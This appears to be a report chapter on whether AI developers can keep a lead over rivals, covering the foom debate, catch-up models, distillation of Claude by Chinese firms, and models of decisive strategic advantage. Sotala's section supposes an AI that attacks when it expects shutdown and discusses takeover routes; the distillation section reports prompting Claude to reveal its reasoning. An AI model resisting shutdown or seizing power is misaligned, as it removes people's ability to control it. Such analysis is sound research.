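In most of the calculations so far, each developer uses only its own improvements. Real developers also read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and train their models on the answers of rival models. If these spillovers are fast enough, a developer can speed up enormously without getting far ahead of its rivals.

### The debate over a single project

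*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. They used "foom" to mean a fast rise in one AI's abilities that leaves everyone else far behind.

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools are unusually good at improving each other, and which keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this huge head start in one of the century's most important technologies, the team displaced almost nobody. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought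 this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

He also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap narrows if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they need inputs from each other, so that the winner's suppliers gain too. It widens if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added some items, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next improvement. They disagreed mainly about which factors would be strong in AI.

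Yudkowsky thought that improvements made inside one AI would mostly stay there. AI projects in 2008 had incompatible designs, and people who wrote a new program hardly ever imported what another program had learned. Even if two copies of the same program learned about apples separately, neither could read what the other had stored. Improvements to an AI's code would be just as hard to share, because an AI can change its own code much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with a different design. He thought AIs might trade abstract insights, but only once they understood AI well enough to do AI research, and he expected one of them to have taken off before then.

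Hanson replied that almost every new technology starts out in many styles and then settles on a few. He added that commercial developers would have good reasons to follow common standards, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share their improvements.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate's predictions, finds that Hanson was clearly right about sharing between AI systems. Most AI systems now use the Transformer, so a better Transformer helps with language, images and speech. Engineers routinely reuse parts of one trained network in another, and they can sometimes merge two versions of a model by averaging their parameters. The review also finds that Hanson was right about computing power, because much of the progress since 2012 came from running older methods on far more of it. This makes it harder for a small, isolated project to get ahead.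 Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts that Hanson considered promising but that leading AI systems turned out not to need.

His claim about timing hasn't held up well so far either. AI can now do a good part of AI research, but no single system has taken off.

In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that became the strongest Go player in the world by playing only against itself. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky wrote that he had lost money betting against rapid improvement in DeepMind's Go programs, and that reality had turned out more extreme than his own position on how fast AI could improve. One company had pulled far ahead with a fairly simple system. But Go is a single game with fixed rules, and AlphaGo Zero didn't redesign itself, so it is weak evidence about whether a self-improving project could outgrow everyone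 else.

Hanson's success on sharing doesn't settle that question. Common designs make it easy for a company to use a rival's improvement once it has it, but the rival can still keep the improvement secret. UberTool planned to do this, and the leading AI companies now do it with many of their improvements. A lead therefore depends on how quickly improvements reach rivals anyway, compared with how quickly the leader makes new ones.

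### A model of catching up

Nelson and Phelps (1965), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion and Economic Growth*, proposed a model of how technology spreads, which they published as an article the following year. Economists have mostly used it for countries, but it works equally well for companies. The leader grows at a rate g. The follower does no research of its own and closes a fixed fraction, f, of the gap per unit of time. Its growth rate is therefore:

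follower's growth rate = f × (leader's level ÷ follower's level − 1)

When the follower is close behind, there is little to copy and it grows slowly. It then falls further behind, which gives it more to copy, so it speeds up. The gap stops widening when the follower grows as fast as the leader, and at that point:

leader's level ÷ follower's level = 1 + g/f

If the leader's efficiency triples every year, g is 1.1 on the logarithmic scale. If f is 3 a year, the follower closes roughly a quarter of the remaining gap every month. The ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's then settles at 1 + 1.1/3, or about 1.4.

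If AI makes the leader's research ten times as fast but copying doesn't speed up, the ratio rises to 1 + 11/3, or about 4.7. If copying also becomes ten times as fast, the ratio stays at 1.4.

| Leader's growth rate (g) | Follower's catch-up rate (f) | Relative advantage | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3 | 1.4 | 3.4 months |
| 11 | 3 | 4.7 | 7 weeks |
| 11 | 30 | 1.4 | 10 days |
| 1.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 8 months |
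| 11 | 1 | 12 | 2.7 months |

In the second row, the time lead halves while the relative advantage more than triples. An outsider who measured only the time lead would think the follower was catching up.

The leader's 4.7-fold advantage at ten times today's pace is much smaller than the 39-fold advantage calculated earlier for a follower that always stays exactly four months behind. This is because an f of 3 is equivalent to a delay that *averages* four months but varies a lot. Some improvements reach the follower within days, which greatly reduces the gap when the leader is moving very fast. In practice there is probably some minimum delay, because the follower has to train a new model before it can use many of the improvements. If two of the four months are unavoidable and the other two vary, the advantage at the faster pace is about 18-fold. At today's pace, all three versions give about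 1.4, so we can't determine from current data which is right.

The model also leaves out the follower's own research. If the follower would grow at 0.8 a year without copying anything, only the difference between the leader's 1.1 and the follower's 0.8 matters, and the ratio falls to 1.1. If the leader's growth rate keeps rising and f doesn't, the ratio never settles.

*Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) compares this model with a logistic one, in which copying gets harder as the gap widens. In the logistic model, the follower's growth rate can never exceed f, however far behind it is. With g at 1.1 and f at 3, the ratio settles at about 1.6, not very different from its value in the first model. But with g at 11 and f at 3, the follower can't keep up, and the ratio grows without limit.

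Benhabib and Spiegel's data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 fit the logistic version better. They estimated that a country needed an average of about 1.8 years of schooling per adult in 1960 to keep up with American productivity growth. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind, though Benhabib and Spiegel don't regard this as a formal test. Schooling has no exact equivalent in an AI company, but a follower could similarly lack the chips or experienced staff to use what it copies. DeepSeek and Alibaba have enough of both now, but they might not if the leader's methods came to depend on much larger stocks of chips.

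Faster research doesn't necessarily give the leading developer a bigger advantage, because copying may speed up just as much. AI should help with much of the work of copying, such as reading papers, reimplementing a rival's method and testing it. It can do less to shorten the wait for a secret to leak or for a rival to release its next model.

### A field that accelerates together

Copying can also change how fast everyone progresses. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) extends the idea of a feedback loop from one developer to several.

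For a single developer, he calculates a reproduction number, which plays much the same role as the loop strength in Cunningham and colleagues' model:

R = χ × a ÷ h

Here a is how much a more capable AI could raise the productivity of research, χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next model, and h is how quickly research gets harder. (Burtsev writes h as σ, which has a different meaning in the earlier sections.) If a is 1.5, χ is 0.6 and h is 1.5, R is 0.6, so each improvement leads to one 60 per cent as large in the next round.

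With several developers, we need a table of numbers, which Burtsev calls K, instead of a single number. It records how strongly each developer's improvements contribute to its own later research and to each rival's. The field as a whole amplifies its own improvements if the table's dominant eigenvalue is above 1, the same kind of condition that determined whether software and chips could accelerate together.

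Suppose three developers each have an R of 0.6, and each unit of improvement at one adds 0.25 to each of the others in the next round. An improvement of 1 at the first developer then leads to 0.6 there and 0.25 at each rival, a total of 1.1. The total rises to 1.21 in the following round and keeps growing by 10 per cent a round. None of the three could sustain this growth alone, because each has an R below 1. After two rounds, the first developer has 0.49 of the 1.21 and the others have 0.36 each, and the shares continue to even out.

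Spillovers in one direction are not enough to raise the eigenvalue above 1. If a leader has an R of 0.9, and a follower has an R of 0.6 and also gains 0.8 from every improvement the leader makes, the follower benefits, but the eigenvalue stays at 0.9 as long as nothing flows back. It rises above 1 if each improvement by the follower adds slightly more than 0.05 to the leader's research. A leader that shuts itself off completely could therefore lose a small but important return flow, although most companies could presumably read their rivals' papers without publishing their own.

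Burtsev uses three simulations to illustrate how this might work. In the first, closed laboratories learn little from each other, and the leader's own R is exactly 1. In the second, open developers each have an R below 1 but share a lot. In the third, rival blocs put in more effort, share unevenly and take longer to absorb each other's advances. He marks human-level AI and superintelligence as points on a scale of capability and measures how long the field takes to get from one to the other.

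| Scenario | Research effort | Delay before gains feed back | Years from the first point to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 6.1 |
| Open developers | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 2.8 |
| Rival blocs | 1.2 | 1 year | 4.4 |

The open developers are fastest over this stretch despite putting in the least effort, although the rival blocs reach the first point earliest. Burtsev calls all the settings illustrative, so the ranking shows only that sharing can outweigh effort. Weaker sharing would change the result.

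Nobody has measured the numbers in such a table. The closest estimate for a single developer may be the loop strength of about 0.59 from Cunningham and colleagues. If several identical developers each had an R of 0.59, each would need to gain at least another 0.41 from its rivals for the field to sustain its own acceleration. But the 0.59 is based partly on efficiency data from many companies' models, so it may already include some of what those companies learn from each other.

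### Building the next model with a rival's model

A rival may be able to benefit from the leader's improvements by using its released models, without copying each improvement. Suppose a company's sixth model helps build its seventh, which helps build its eighth. Once the eighth is released, a rival can pay to use it to help build a ninth. The rival would then have the best model without having paid to develop the seventh and eighth. This fast-follower argument suggests that self-improvement could erode a lead instead of extending it, because the leader would be selling rivals the models that speed up its own development.

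The leader doesn't have to sell its best model. It can use that model internally and release a weaker one, or release AI that is excellent at one narrow job and poor at research. It could also sell the products its AI makes, or limit how much each customer can use the AI. If running AI researchers takes a lot of computing, a usage limit would leave the rival with too few of them to matter.

If efficiency triples every year, holding a model back for three months gives the leader AI researchers that are about 1.3 times as efficient as those its rivals can rent, or about 16 times if progress is ten times as fast. So companies have little reason to hold models back now but might have a strong reason later. Holding back also means giving up revenue, which matters in Hoffman's model because a company has to keep buying chips. If a second leading company releases a model of about the same quality,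 the first gives up that revenue without keeping good AI researchers from its rivals.

Companies can also forbid customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. OpenAI's terms generally do so, with some exceptions, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Such terms probably deter a large American company, which OpenAI could sue, but are much less likely to deter someone abroad using a false name.

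Even unlimited access to the leader's AI researchers wouldn't make the follower equal to the leader. Renting them doesn't necessarily give the follower the leader's secret training methods, so their work would start from the follower's own algorithms. The follower also needs its own chips for experiments and training. If labour has a third of the weight in research and the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 1, renting ten times as many AI researchers without adding chips raises research output only about 2.2-fold. The follower would also be sending its research questions and code to its main competitor.

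Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to build training infrastructure and to advance its research on model design and on practice environments for training (Infobae, *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto*, 2026). This is very close to the fast-follower argument, but nobody has published evidence of how much Claude helped Alibaba. The case also illustrates the risk to the follower, since Anthropic apparently saw enough to tell what Alibaba was working on.

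### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but object when rivals distill them. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in early 2025, and the accusations have since become much more detailed.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic argued that a competitor can acquire capabilities this way in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently.

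By October it was accusing seven Chinese companies. Infobae reports the following totals from Anthropic:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | more than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | more than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | more than 3.4 million | June to July |

Alibaba's total alone is nine times the February figure for all three companies, although some of the increase could come from better detection by Anthropic. The most valuable material was Claude's reasoning, the text it writes while working through a problem. Alibaba allegedly made Claude reveal this text by adding a fixed instruction to every request, then used the results to train its Qwen models. Moonshot allegedly forwarded its customers' questions to Claude and passed off the answers as coming from its Kimi models.

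Seeing a model's reasoning helps a follower more than seeing only its answers, because the reasoning gives the new model a method to imitate. But distillation can only bring a model close to the one it learns from. The follower doesn't learn how the leader trained that model or how to build a better one. In the catch-up model, distillation raises f and does little for the follower's own research.

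Most of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the matter. Moonshot has denied that it develops its models through distillation. American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of distillation in an advisory of 8 September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes, however, that the disclosures don't measure how important the practice is to Chinese AI as a whole. Counting exchanges can't measure this, since a few thousand well-chosen ones might teach a model more than millions of ordinary ones.

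Defences against distillation seem to work to some extent. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic says that new safeguards have cut distillation of Claude by 90 to 99 per cent. It banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours. As a result of the measures, Anthropic turned away significant revenue, some developers had to update their software, and a small share of legitimate requests are blocked. The company expects that it and those trying to copy Claude will keep adapting to each other indefinitely, and says it hasn't yet faced a really sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the new defences.

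If one leader blocks copying, a follower can copy another. According to IBTimes UK, anonymous sources told The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models after Anthropic tightened its defences. Nobody has independently verified this, but OpenAI announced on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and it linked a core group to Moonshot. When several companies have models of similar quality, how fast followers can copy depends largely on the company with the weakest defences.

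The new defences could eventually show how much distillation matters. Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average. If the lag grows over the next year, distillation was probably a major reason it was short. If the lag stays the same, either the Chinese companies were doing most of the work themselves or they found another source, and it would be hard to tell which.

### Open weights, papers, staff and theft

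Open-weight models spread capability more easily, because using them doesn't require an account that the developer could close. They have recently lagged the leading models by about four months, so any company with enough chips can run AI researchers that are only that far behind, whatever the leaders do to protect their own models. A company that downloads an open-weight model gets the finished model but not necessarily the data or the training method.

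Capabilities can also spread through distillation first and then through open weights. CNN Chile reports that, according to Anthropic, Zhipu distilled cybersecurity skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3. Zhipu then released GLM-5.3 with open weights, and an American government centre rated it the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. If Anthropic is right, the release made skills that American companies had tried to restrict available to anyone.

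Published research lets rivals learn the method itself, and the Transformer and Muon both spread this way. The leading developers now publish much less. Anthropic, for example, recently removed METR's evidence. Chinese developers, however, release many of their best models openly. The return flow that strengthens a leader's loop in Burtsev's model may therefore now come largely from the followers.

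Some knowledge reaches rival developers only when researchers change jobs. Papers rarely list failed experiments, and a finished model doesn't reveal them, but a researcher who moves to a rival remembers at least some of them. Someone who knew which of the 700 changes tried by Karpathy's agent were useful could skip all the others. Burtsev names the shared labour market as one of the channels between developers but doesn't estimate how large that channel is. It may become less important as AI does more of the research, because AI systems can't leave for another company and fewer people will know the details of what those systems found.

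Theft would have the largest immediate effect. A company that stole the leader's parameters could immediately run the leader's best model, even if the leader never meant to release it, without any terms of use or usage limits. But a rival with far fewer chips wouldn't keep up for long after one theft, because the leader would progress faster from the same starting point. Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal by the time AI doubles the pace of its research.

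## Models in which a lead becomes permanent

If a leader's progress speeds up and copying doesn't, the ratio of the leader's capabilities to its followers' can grow without limit. Several writers have asked whether one developer or country could get so far ahead this way that nobody could ever catch up. Bostrom calls the extreme case a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A developer with this advantage might choose not to use it, or might try and fail.

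In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that such an advantage is more likely if the takeoff (the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence) is fast, because a fast takeoff is short compared with the usual lead between competing projects. If a rival is six months behind and the takeoff lasts one month, the leader finishes five months before the rival starts. If the takeoff lasts ten years, the two projects overlap for nine and a half years, and the rival can use that time to copy, buy or steal what it lacks.

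### Kokotajlo's argument about slow takeoffs

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, thought a slow takeoff could produce a decisive advantage too. His starting point was a prediction by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Many people inferred that progress would be spread across too many projects for any one of them to dominate. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted the prediction but put the chance that one project could still take over the world at 30 per cent or more. He had four main premises:

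1. In the past 300 years, a 30-year lead over everyone else would several times have been enough to conquer the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of beating the entire world of 1910.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years should be worth as much as 30 years was then.
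3. Leaks and spying won't speed up nearly as much, because people and their institutions will stay much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first bomb.
4. A leading project can afford to keep its discoveries secret for several years. DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company kept paying.

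Kokotajlo used a toy model to explain why a single project wouldn't have to out-invent the rest of the world combined, though sceptics often told him it would. Every project can use all public discoveries as well as its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most to work with, even if it makes only a small fraction of the world's discoveries. If this also makes it discover things faster, its stock of secrets will grow faster than anyone else's.

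The historical premise is doubtful. If the Germany of 1939 had been moved back to 1910, it would have lost its suppliers of fuel and materials, and might have run out before it conquered much. Britain also tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, and failed. Kokotajlo replied that technology leaks out of a whole economy much more easily than out of one AI project.

His arithmetic also contains a slip. In his example, the leader starts a year ahead, and spying, sales and leaks reduce this to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed they equal only 5 to 50 years. They would equal 30 years or more only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

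### The mistake he found

A few months later, Kokotajlo noticed a bigger problem. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused leads measured in "number-of-hoarded-ideas" with leads measured in clock time.

Suppose every project gains access to 100 new ideas a year, most of them public, and the leader has 300 that nobody else has. A rival needs three years to reach the leader's current level. If ideas arrive ten times as fast for everyone, the rival needs less than four months. The leader would then need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

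A lead of 0.3 years at ten times the speed is worth as much as a three-year lead at the old speed, because both amount to three years of the old progress. Under Kokotajlo's first premise, conquering the world required 30 years of that progress, so the general speed-up brings the leader no closer to a decisive advantage. By his revised estimate, holding a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

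He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. This is what happens if every project keeps all its ideas secret. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the time gap shrinks greatly.

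In the comments on his review, Kokotajlo wrote that the corrected argument leads to nearly the opposite conclusion, that a decisive advantage becomes less likely as research is more widely distributed. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive, and that leads of this length were reasonably common. He thought that doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one corporation to gain a decisive advantage, though this figure is a guess and doesn't come from the toy model. He also thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely with AI than it had been in the past, because leaks may not speed up as much as research does.

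### Routes that don't need a growing technology lead

Christiano objected that a company that hoards its technology gives up revenue it could spend on computing and research. If AI is valuable enough to transform the economy, companies that sell theirs should soon outgrow the company that hoards. He thought this would hold until a project was already a large fraction of the world economy, and by then it would look more like a coalition of states than a company.

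But Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually "win a war handily", and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was imagining a company that took over the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps less legal methods, not one that went to war with it.

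An AI could also win without being far ahead in general. Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* argues that a fast takeoff is sufficient for a decisive advantage but not necessary. The AI needs only some offensive ability that exceeds humanity's defences. Since defenders have to stop every attack, a small edge in one crucial field might be enough. How quickly returns to self-improvement diminish would then matter much less.

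Sotala also describes what might hold such an AI back. If it depends on power stations that people run, it has to avoid destroying the economy until it can run power stations itself. If it cares about people who are alive now, it has to find less destructive methods, which probably require more skill. An AI that expects people to shut it down might attack anyway, even if it wasn't sure it could rebuild afterwards. His argument is about what an AI could do with a given advantage, so it doesn't explain why one developer's AI would get that advantage long before the others.

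### The RAND model

A lead could also become permanent through ordinary economic growth. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models two competing blocs of countries after AI can do all human work. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until no feasible policy lets the follower restore the balance in time to matter.

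The model tracks four gaps between the leader and the follower: technology (T), deployment (D), hardware (H) and income (Y). Deployment means how much of the economy's work AI does. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the blocs are equal. Once the leader's initial advantages have faded, the rules, with simpler letters than Sytsma's, are:

yearly change in T = a × T + b × D

yearly change in D = c × T + d × D

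yearly change in H = m × Y + n × H

The number *a* is negative if a technology lead fades because the follower copies it, and positive if better AI helps the leader build still better AI. The number *b* measures how much a bloc learns from using AI, and *c* measures how much the use of AI rises as AI improves. Leads in deployment and hardware fade at rates *d* and *n*, which are always negative. The number *m* is the effect of extra income on hardware. Income (Y) depends on technology (T), deployment (D) and ordinary capital. If investment adjusts quickly, Y is T + D.

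When there is enough hardware, the gaps close only if both of these conditions hold:

a + d < 0 and a × d > b × c

If *a* is positive, the second condition always fails and the gaps grow. They can also grow when *a* is negative, if use improves the technology and better technology increases use strongly enough. Sytsma calls this feedback loop a development flywheel.

Suppose the leader starts about 10 per cent ahead in both technology and deployment, which makes its income 22 per cent higher than the follower's. If *a* and *d* are both −0.2, each lead would fade by about 18 per cent a year on its own. After 20 years, the leader's income is only 3 per cent higher than the follower's if *b* and *c* are 0.1, but 4.4 times as high if they are 0.3.

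A hardware shortage slows the flywheel, because a bloc can't use more AI than its chips can run. But the richer bloc can also buy more chips. The gap between the blocs then grows if:

b × m > a × (n + m)

With *a* and *n* at −0.2 and *m* at 0.05, this requires a *b* above 0.6. If *m* is 0.1, a *b* above 0.2 is enough. So a shortage of chips can protect the leader if the leader spends enough of its extra income on chips. Slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but can't stop a flywheel that is already strong enough.

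Sytsma illustrates the model with four scenarios. In each, the leader has the same advantages for the first six months.

| Scenario | a | b | c | d | Result over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.25 | The follower catches up |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.15 | A limited gap persists |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.2 | The gap becomes extreme |
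| Intelligence explosion | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | The gap becomes extreme |

The "stable gap" stays limited only because chips are scarce. With plentiful hardware it would grow, because 0.2 × 0.4 is greater than 0.15 × 0.15.

### What the RAND simulations show

Sytsma also ran 4,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. The blocs converged in about 20 per cent of runs. In the rest, the gap was growing but still small, with the leader about 30 per cent richer on average after 20 years. A longer initial advantage made an extreme gap more likely, but the share of runs that converged was about the same whether the advantage lasted three months or two years.

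Sytsma makes clear that these shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range for *a*. He drew *a* uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so a technology lead reinforced itself in about five eighths of the runs. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme gaps, which means that an extreme gap appeared in roughly 78 per cent of the runs with a positive *a* and about 5 per cent of the others. More than half of the runs with a negative *a* converged.

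The upper limit of 0.5 comes from a rough calculation. Recent software progress is about 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale, and Sytsma assumes that automated research would make it four times as fast, adding 4.2. He also assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that the leader keeps a quarter of its gain after others copy it, which leaves about 0.53. This figure is how much faster the leader's technology would improve each year. The calculation doesn't justify the model's stronger assumption that *a* multiplies the existing gap, which makes the leader's extra speed keep rising as it pulls ahead.

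Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. A moderate effort to restrict the leader's technology, chips and investment prevented an extreme gap in about 68 per cent of cases where *a* was negative, but in only 6 per cent where it was positive. A stronger effort raised these figures to 93 and 12 per cent. Acting earlier generally helped, especially when *a* was positive. The results for a negative *a* come from only about 80 runs.

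The model leaves out alliances, trade between the blocs, and AI that escapes its owners' control. It also holds every parameter constant for 20 years. Sytsma notes that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, the gap could become very large but finite instead of growing without limit.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In Sytsma's model, feedback between technology, use and investment makes a lead grow. Davidson's argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) is simpler and depends only on size. If all countries grew exponentially at the same rate, their shares of world output would stay the same, but Davidson expects growth to keep speeding up once AI and robots can do all the work, including building more robots. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

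His illustration assumes that an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, which corresponds to a feedback exponent of 2. Suppose one country produces 60 units a year and grows at 6 per cent, while the rest of the world produces 40 and grows at 4 per cent.

| Years | Leading country | Rest of the world | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
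| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

Both economies are on the same growth path, and the larger one is about eight years further along it. Its share rises slowly at first and then very quickly.

If countries trade freely, a lead depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off, the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

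However, no country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson replies that a sudden break in trade would hurt everyone. If output fell by two-thirds everywhere, the leader would keep its share and could still outgrow the rest. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

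Davidson finds the objection from copying much stronger. The leader has to invent new technology, while other countries can take apart its products, train models on its AI's answers or learn from its announcements. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. German workers following instructions from American AI might build advanced robots in German factories. To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales and exclude friendly democracies. Davidson thinks it is most likely to do so if a small group seizes power, or if the United States and its allies extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries.

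A bloc might also hesitate to set a precedent, because if 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doesn't think this risk would necessarily stop them, since a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold the bloc together, and a single country's government could prevent a split.

Even total economic dominance might not last, because other countries could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Claiming resources in space could make the lead permanent. A country that produced 90 per cent of world output and claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's energy would keep its advantage after technology stopped improving. A smaller country could dominate this way only if the first to arrive could claim far more than its share.

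Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It might start with $1 trillion of factories and robots, against about $400 trillion of physical capital elsewhere. If its rivals were nine months from matching its AI, its capital would have to double every month to exceed the rest of the world's before they caught up. He first thought such rapid doubling unlikely, but later found it more plausible because AI would probably be far more capable by then.

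### How fast copying would be

In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo argues that Davidson overestimates how much copying would help other countries keep up. If one country progresses 100 times as fast as normal while the others still rely on human engineers, he argues, the others' copies of its technology will be obsolete before they are finished. He adds that AI researchers would be harder to spy on than people. He thinks even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a big enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

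Davidson had assumed that the other countries would have powerful AI too, in which case copying should speed up about as much as invention, so they disagree largely about how good the followers' AI would be. Davidson accepts that a six-month lead in a very fast software explosion might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. That could make copying too slow. But software progress would eventually level off, and if building factories and robots then took years, the followers would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the industrial expansion to be too fast for that.

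Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagree about bargaining power. Davidson thinks a company such as ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and work with the second-best AI developer. Kokotajlo expects the leader to buy out or outmanoeuvre any company that refused to work with it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment questions whether economic dominance would bring control at all. The American economy is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but North Korea's nuclear weapons still deter the United States from imposing its will there. Davidson replies that a large enough lead in technology might eventually overcome that deterrent.

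### The assumptions that make the gap grow

Each argument depends on one assumption about returns and another about spillovers.

| Argument | Returns | Spillovers |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | High enough for the leader to finish before its rival starts | Too slow to matter in that time |
| Kokotajlo (2019) | Research speed rises in proportion to the ideas a project can use | Public ideas reach everyone, and secret ones rarely leak |
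| Sytsma | A technology lead feeds itself in most simulations | Copying happens at a constant rate |
| Davidson | An economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size | The leader blocks most copying |

In Davidson's case, dominance depends heavily on how steeply growth accelerates. With a feedback exponent of 2, a country that starts with 60 per cent of world output reaches 90 per cent after its economy has grown 16-fold. With an exponent of 1.5, its economy has to grow about 80-fold, and with 1.1, more than 50 million-fold. The last figure is far beyond Davidson and colleagues' limit of about 100,000-fold growth in chip production on Earth, so growth could accelerate for a long time and still reach physical limits before the leader dominated. Dominance is also harder with a smaller initial majority. Even with an exponent of 2, a country that starts with 51 per cent has to grow its economy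 about 200-fold.

Sytsma's result is just as sensitive to copying. Suppose *a* is 0.5, the most explosive value he allows, and deployment has no effect. If the follower also catches up in the way Nelson and Phelps proposed, at a rate of only 0.1 a year, the leader's technology levels off at about 14 times the follower's. At a rate of 0.5 or more, the follower catches up completely. The earlier example of AI companies used a rate of 3, but nobody has measured the actual rate. It could fall sharply if the leader stopped selling its best models.

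## Objections to inferring the outcome from research speed

The arguments for a permanent lead all infer power over rivals from fast research, and people have objected to that inference on four grounds. The size of an advantage may depend on the scale we use to measure it. AI may get better at research without getting better at much else. Better AI may be slow to bring wealth or power. And the leader may choose to slow down.

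### Capability has no natural scale

In the earlier example with a feedback exponent of 1, both developers grow exponentially and the follower starts five weeks late. The table adds a second scale, the natural logarithm of the same levels.

| Years since the leader started | Scale | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 1.65 | 1.49 | 1.105 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | log A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.1 |
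| 10 | A | 22,026 | 19,930 | 1.105 | 2,096 |
| 10 | log A | 10 | 9.9 | 1.01 | 0.1 |

If the leader's A stays a constant multiple of the follower's as both grow, the absolute gap between them becomes huge. Measured in log A, the gap stays constant and the leader's relative advantage nearly disappears. The follower is five weeks behind on either scale, because changing the scale doesn't change the date on which anyone reaches a given level.

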